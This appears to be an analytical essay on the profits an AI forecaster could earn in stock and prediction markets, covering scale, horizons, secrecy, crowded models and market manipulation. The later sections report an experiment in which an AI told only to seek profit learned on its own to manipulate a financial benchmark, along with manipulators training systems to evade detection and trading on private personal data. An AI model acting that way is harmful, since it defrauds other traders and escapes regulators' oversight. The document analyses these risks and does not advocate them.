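The reward for better forecasts is larger under the square-root law, where profit grows as the cube of the edge, but only until orders become too large. For the share with 2% volatility and $1 billion of daily trading, a trader whose forecasts have a correlation of about 0.32 with the day's price change would typically want to buy 10% of the day's volume, the largest order for which the law is well supported. This would earn about $210,000 if the trader could sell without cost. If the trader still bought 10% of volume, a perfect forecast would earn about $1.6 million for a typical price change.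 That is 7.5 times as much, compared with 32 times if profit kept growing as the cube of the edge.

### More markets

Forecasting twice as many equally profitable markets doubles the total profit, but risk grows more slowly. A trader with 100 independent bets of the same size makes 100 times the average profit of one bet with only ten times the typical variation, and can therefore safely borrow more to trade.

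An AI has a clear advantage over a human forecaster because it can bet on hundreds of different contracts a week. A human may need hours to find and study one mispriced contract, and can then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. A forecast that Astral Codex Ten ordered from the company FutureSearch took five minutes and cost $8. With an edge of 14 cents a contract, a trader would on average recover that cost by buying 58 contracts.

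The profit from better forecasts is concentrated in a few markets. *Empirical Limitations on High Frequency Trading Profitability*, which studies ten-second foresight in US shares, implies that 19 of the busiest shares would provide about a third of the profit from all 6,279, so expanding from those 19 to the full set would only triple the profit. A trader in a small market soon runs out of people to buy from. Large markets have enough sellers for a substantial profit, but many other people are also forecasting prices there.

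Trading in more markets adds less profit when the markets are related than when they are independent. An AI that correctly predicts a rise in interest rates may find 200 stocks that will fall, but market makers can learn from its first few sales and lower the prices of the others before it sells them.

### Longer horizons and faster trading

Forecasting further ahead increases capacity, because prices move more in a year than in a day. A share with 2% daily volatility typically moves about 32% in a year. A trader can also build a position over weeks, letting the price impact of each purchase fade before making the next.

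The drawback of long-term forecasts is slower growth. In Alpha Architect's test of perfect five-year foresight in US shares, the portfolio grew by about 29% a year, and at that rate $1 million takes 27 years to become $1 billion. Someone who perfectly foresaw one ordinary share's daily moves could make the same gain in less than two years, if their orders never moved the price. A trader who begins with little money would therefore start with short-term forecasts and move to longer ones as the account became too large for the short-term ones.

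Trading on a long-term forecast also ties up capital and exposes a trader who has borrowed to forced selling. Such forecasts are harder to check too, since a trader must wait ten years to learn whether a ten-year forecast was right. Astral Codex Ten notes that there is less evidence about AI's skill on long-term and unusual questions.

Trading faster adds less to profit than predicting further ahead. In Kyle's model, continuous trading at most doubles the profit of a single informed trader, and rivals with the same information lose most of their profit by racing to trade on it. *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, a CFA Institute paper, suggests that fast algorithms could shrink the time prices take to absorb news to "levels previously unimaginable". Slow traders would then lose any short-lived edge, but the extra speed would not add much to a fast trader's profit.

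### Facts nobody else has

One LessWrong commenter imagined an AI that used data from Google, Facebook or the US National Security Agency to identify the patients in a drug trial and see how they were doing. Better reasoning from public records could not replace such data, and rivals without access to it could not copy the forecast.

Wellman (2025), in *Understanding the implications of advanced AI on financial markets*, argues that companies holding vast amounts of private information about people could have an extraordinary advantage if they traded on it. AI systems that converse fluently could also collect new facts by questioning people.

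Private facts protect a trader from competition the most, because traders who each know something different do not compete away one another's profits. But the number of shares for sale still limits how much a trader can make from each fact. Suppose the drug company's owners would sell 5 million shares at prices spread evenly between $10 and $20. The AI could buy them at an average of $15 and make $25 million. It would need 40 such discoveries to make $1 billion. Trading on stolen or confidential medical data could also break the law.

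### A secret lead or a shared advance

A sudden, private improvement is worth more than a gradual one because other people have not yet adjusted to it. In the earlier example, a trader who improved in secret earned twice as much until market makers noticed. Mollick's expectation of secrecy therefore fits the theory well.

Secrecy also requires trading less, since large orders attract attention. Capital Gains describes a strategy that can make $1 million a year with a 50% annual chance that someone copies it, or $500,000 a year with a 20% chance. If copying ends the profit, the aggressive version lasts two years on average and makes $2 million, while the quieter one lasts five years and makes $2.5 million.

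Trading on a pattern can even remove the evidence a rival would need to find it. Suppose a large seller usually pushes a share's price down by 1% before the price recovers. If one trader starts buying when the price has fallen 0.5%, later data will show a smaller fall and a weaker recovery. A careful rival may still notice the pattern and start buying after a fall of 0.45%, which leaves less profit for the first trader.

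Newcomers can sometimes gain a lead over experienced firms. *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* points out that funds run by human stock pickers adopted new kinds of data faster than quantitative funds, whose existing methods could not easily handle data with gaps and short histories. AI systems that automate the whole research process could give outsiders a similar opportunity. The lack of announcements is not much evidence that no one has succeeded, since a lab would say nothing whether or not it had a working system.

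Most of the improvement in forecasting so far seems to be widely available. An AI forecaster is usually a public model such as ChatGPT or Claude, with extra software to guide its research. Metaculus, a forecasting website, estimated that this software improved forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. If a trader's lead lasted nine months, $1 million growing at 2% a day would become about $42 million. A lab that started at the $100 million capacity would make about $380 million in the same time.

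When many traders use the same models, their forecasts overlap, their combined profit falls, and they may lose money at the same time. The McCombs School of Business warns that dozens of funds that build on two or three AI models and read the same earnings reports will end up with the same positions. It cites the summer of 2025, when funds that bet on some shares and against others lost an estimated 4% in under two months while the market rose 8%. In the "quant quake" of 2007, funds that had borrowed money to hold similar positions all had to sell at once.

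A new forecaster also changes the prices that existing forecasters learn from. In Shimao's model, one trader's better algorithm can change the data that other traders' algorithms receive, even if those algorithms stay the same. A strategy that worked on last year's prices may then fail without any change in the companies.

### Who will be left to trade with

Prediction markets have grown from an obscure hobby into a multibillion-dollar industry, giving forecasters many new counterparties. New contracts can attract people who would not otherwise bet, though some of the money bet on them will be moved from older contracts. Brunnermeier says cheap personal advice from AI could also bring more people into financial markets.

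Whether the newcomers enlarge the pool depends on the AI advice they get. A family that buys an index fund and holds it for 30 years loses almost nothing to better forecasters. AI advice might also persuade existing investors to stop picking shares, or keep them from overpaying when they trade. Wellman expects even small investors to have software that carries out their orders. Such software could split up a purchase and wait for a good price.

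In Kyle's model, the effect of liquidity traders leaving depends on whether they trade independently of one another. If half of them leave and the rest still buy and sell independently at random, the typical imbalance between their buy and sell orders falls by only 29%, and the informed trader's profit falls from $250,000 to about $177,000.

Shared advice could instead greatly increase the profit from superior prediction. Suppose the 10,000 liquidity traders in the earlier example, who each buy or sell 1,000 shares, now consult the same AI, and the correlation between any two people's orders becomes 1%. The typical imbalance rises from 100,000 shares to about 1 million, because the small common tendency does not cancel out. A perfect forecaster's profit rises tenfold, to about $2.5 million, as long as the orders are still unrelated to the share's value and market makers cannot predict whether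 the advice will lead people to buy or sell. If market makers can consult the same AI, they may adjust the price in advance and take much of the gain.

For decades, index funds have reduced the pool of investors from whom better forecasters can profit, because fewer people choose their own shares. Brunnermeier thinks AI could weaken this trend in his adverse scenario, where people cannot understand AI traders and prices become less informative. Index investors rely on other people's research to keep prices accurate, so index funds would become less attractive. People who went back to choosing their own shares would then trade against better forecasters than before.

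Central banks could lose much more. A bank that promises to defend its currency at a fixed rate must keep buying at that rate, while an ordinary market maker would lower its bid. Suppose a central bank has $10 billion of reserves and its currency is about to fall by 10%. Traders who foresee the fall can sell the bank $10 billion of the currency and make about $1 billion. Brunnermeier fears that AI traders will also learn to manoeuvre central banks into supplying emergency money. In both cases the public pays, and the traders' profits are limited by the bank's reserves or its willingness to act.

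The LessWrong commenter's last stage, in which everyone is afraid to trade, would be a poor result for the AI. Once the spread is wide enough, widening it further loses more income than it brings in, so a single dominant trader would stop widening it at that point. Competing traders might not stop, and could close the market, because each one gains from making another informed trade while all of them share the loss when ordinary traders leave.

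### Changing the outcome

Another LessWrong commenter suggested that a trader can "be the news" by researching a weak company, betting against its shares and then publishing the findings.

If the findings are true, publishing them mainly shortens the wait for the price to adjust. A trader who knows that a $50 share is worth $40 may have to hold the bet for a year before others agree. A convincing report could bring the price down in a day, freeing the money for the next bet and reducing the risk of a forced exit. The trader still has to find people willing to buy at nearly $50 before the report comes out. A reputation for accurate reports would make later ones more convincing, but it would also make buyers wary of anyone who seemed to be selling early.

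Traders who spread false reports or create artificial prices don't need to forecast. In the earlier example of price impact, buying 20,000 shares raises the price by 50 cents, and buying and reselling them might cost the trader up to $20,000. If the trader also holds contracts that pay according to the closing price of 1 million shares, the 50-cent rise is worth $500,000, paid by whoever sold the contracts. The manipulation of Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract worked much the same way.

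An AI may learn to manipulate markets without anyone asking it to. Wellman describes his group's experiment in which an AI, told only to seek profit, learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, a published price used to settle contracts. Much of the law on manipulation depends on intent, and it is unclear how that applies to an algorithm that found the method by itself. AI could also write the misleading messages that people use to inflate a share's price before selling it.

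Regulators can use AI to detect manipulation, but manipulators can train their systems against the same detectors. In one of Wellman's studies, evading detection also made the manipulation less effective, but he says nobody can be sure this will always be true. The limit on forecasting accuracy doesn't apply to manipulators, but they still need other traders to lose money to them. Those traders may leave, or the platform may change its rules, as Polymarket did.

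Founding a company avoids that problem because customers can gain too, so they have no reason to leave when the company profits. Its income can therefore grow far beyond what liquidity traders are willing to lose. Capital Gains argues that an AI able to predict how professional traders will react could make more money selling advertising, since it could also predict what millions of other people will buy. The largest fortunes in the United States come mostly from owning companies, especially software companies. The fictional AI on LessWrong likewise plans to earn trillions of dollars by replacing call centres, media companies and software firms.

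A lab could combine a business with trading by betting against a competitor's shares before releasing a product that would hurt that competitor, much as activist investors buy shares before announcing their campaigns. Its forecast would be excellent because it controlled the release. Demand for the product would determine the lab's income from it, but the trading profit would still depend on how many people bought the competitor's shares before the announcement.
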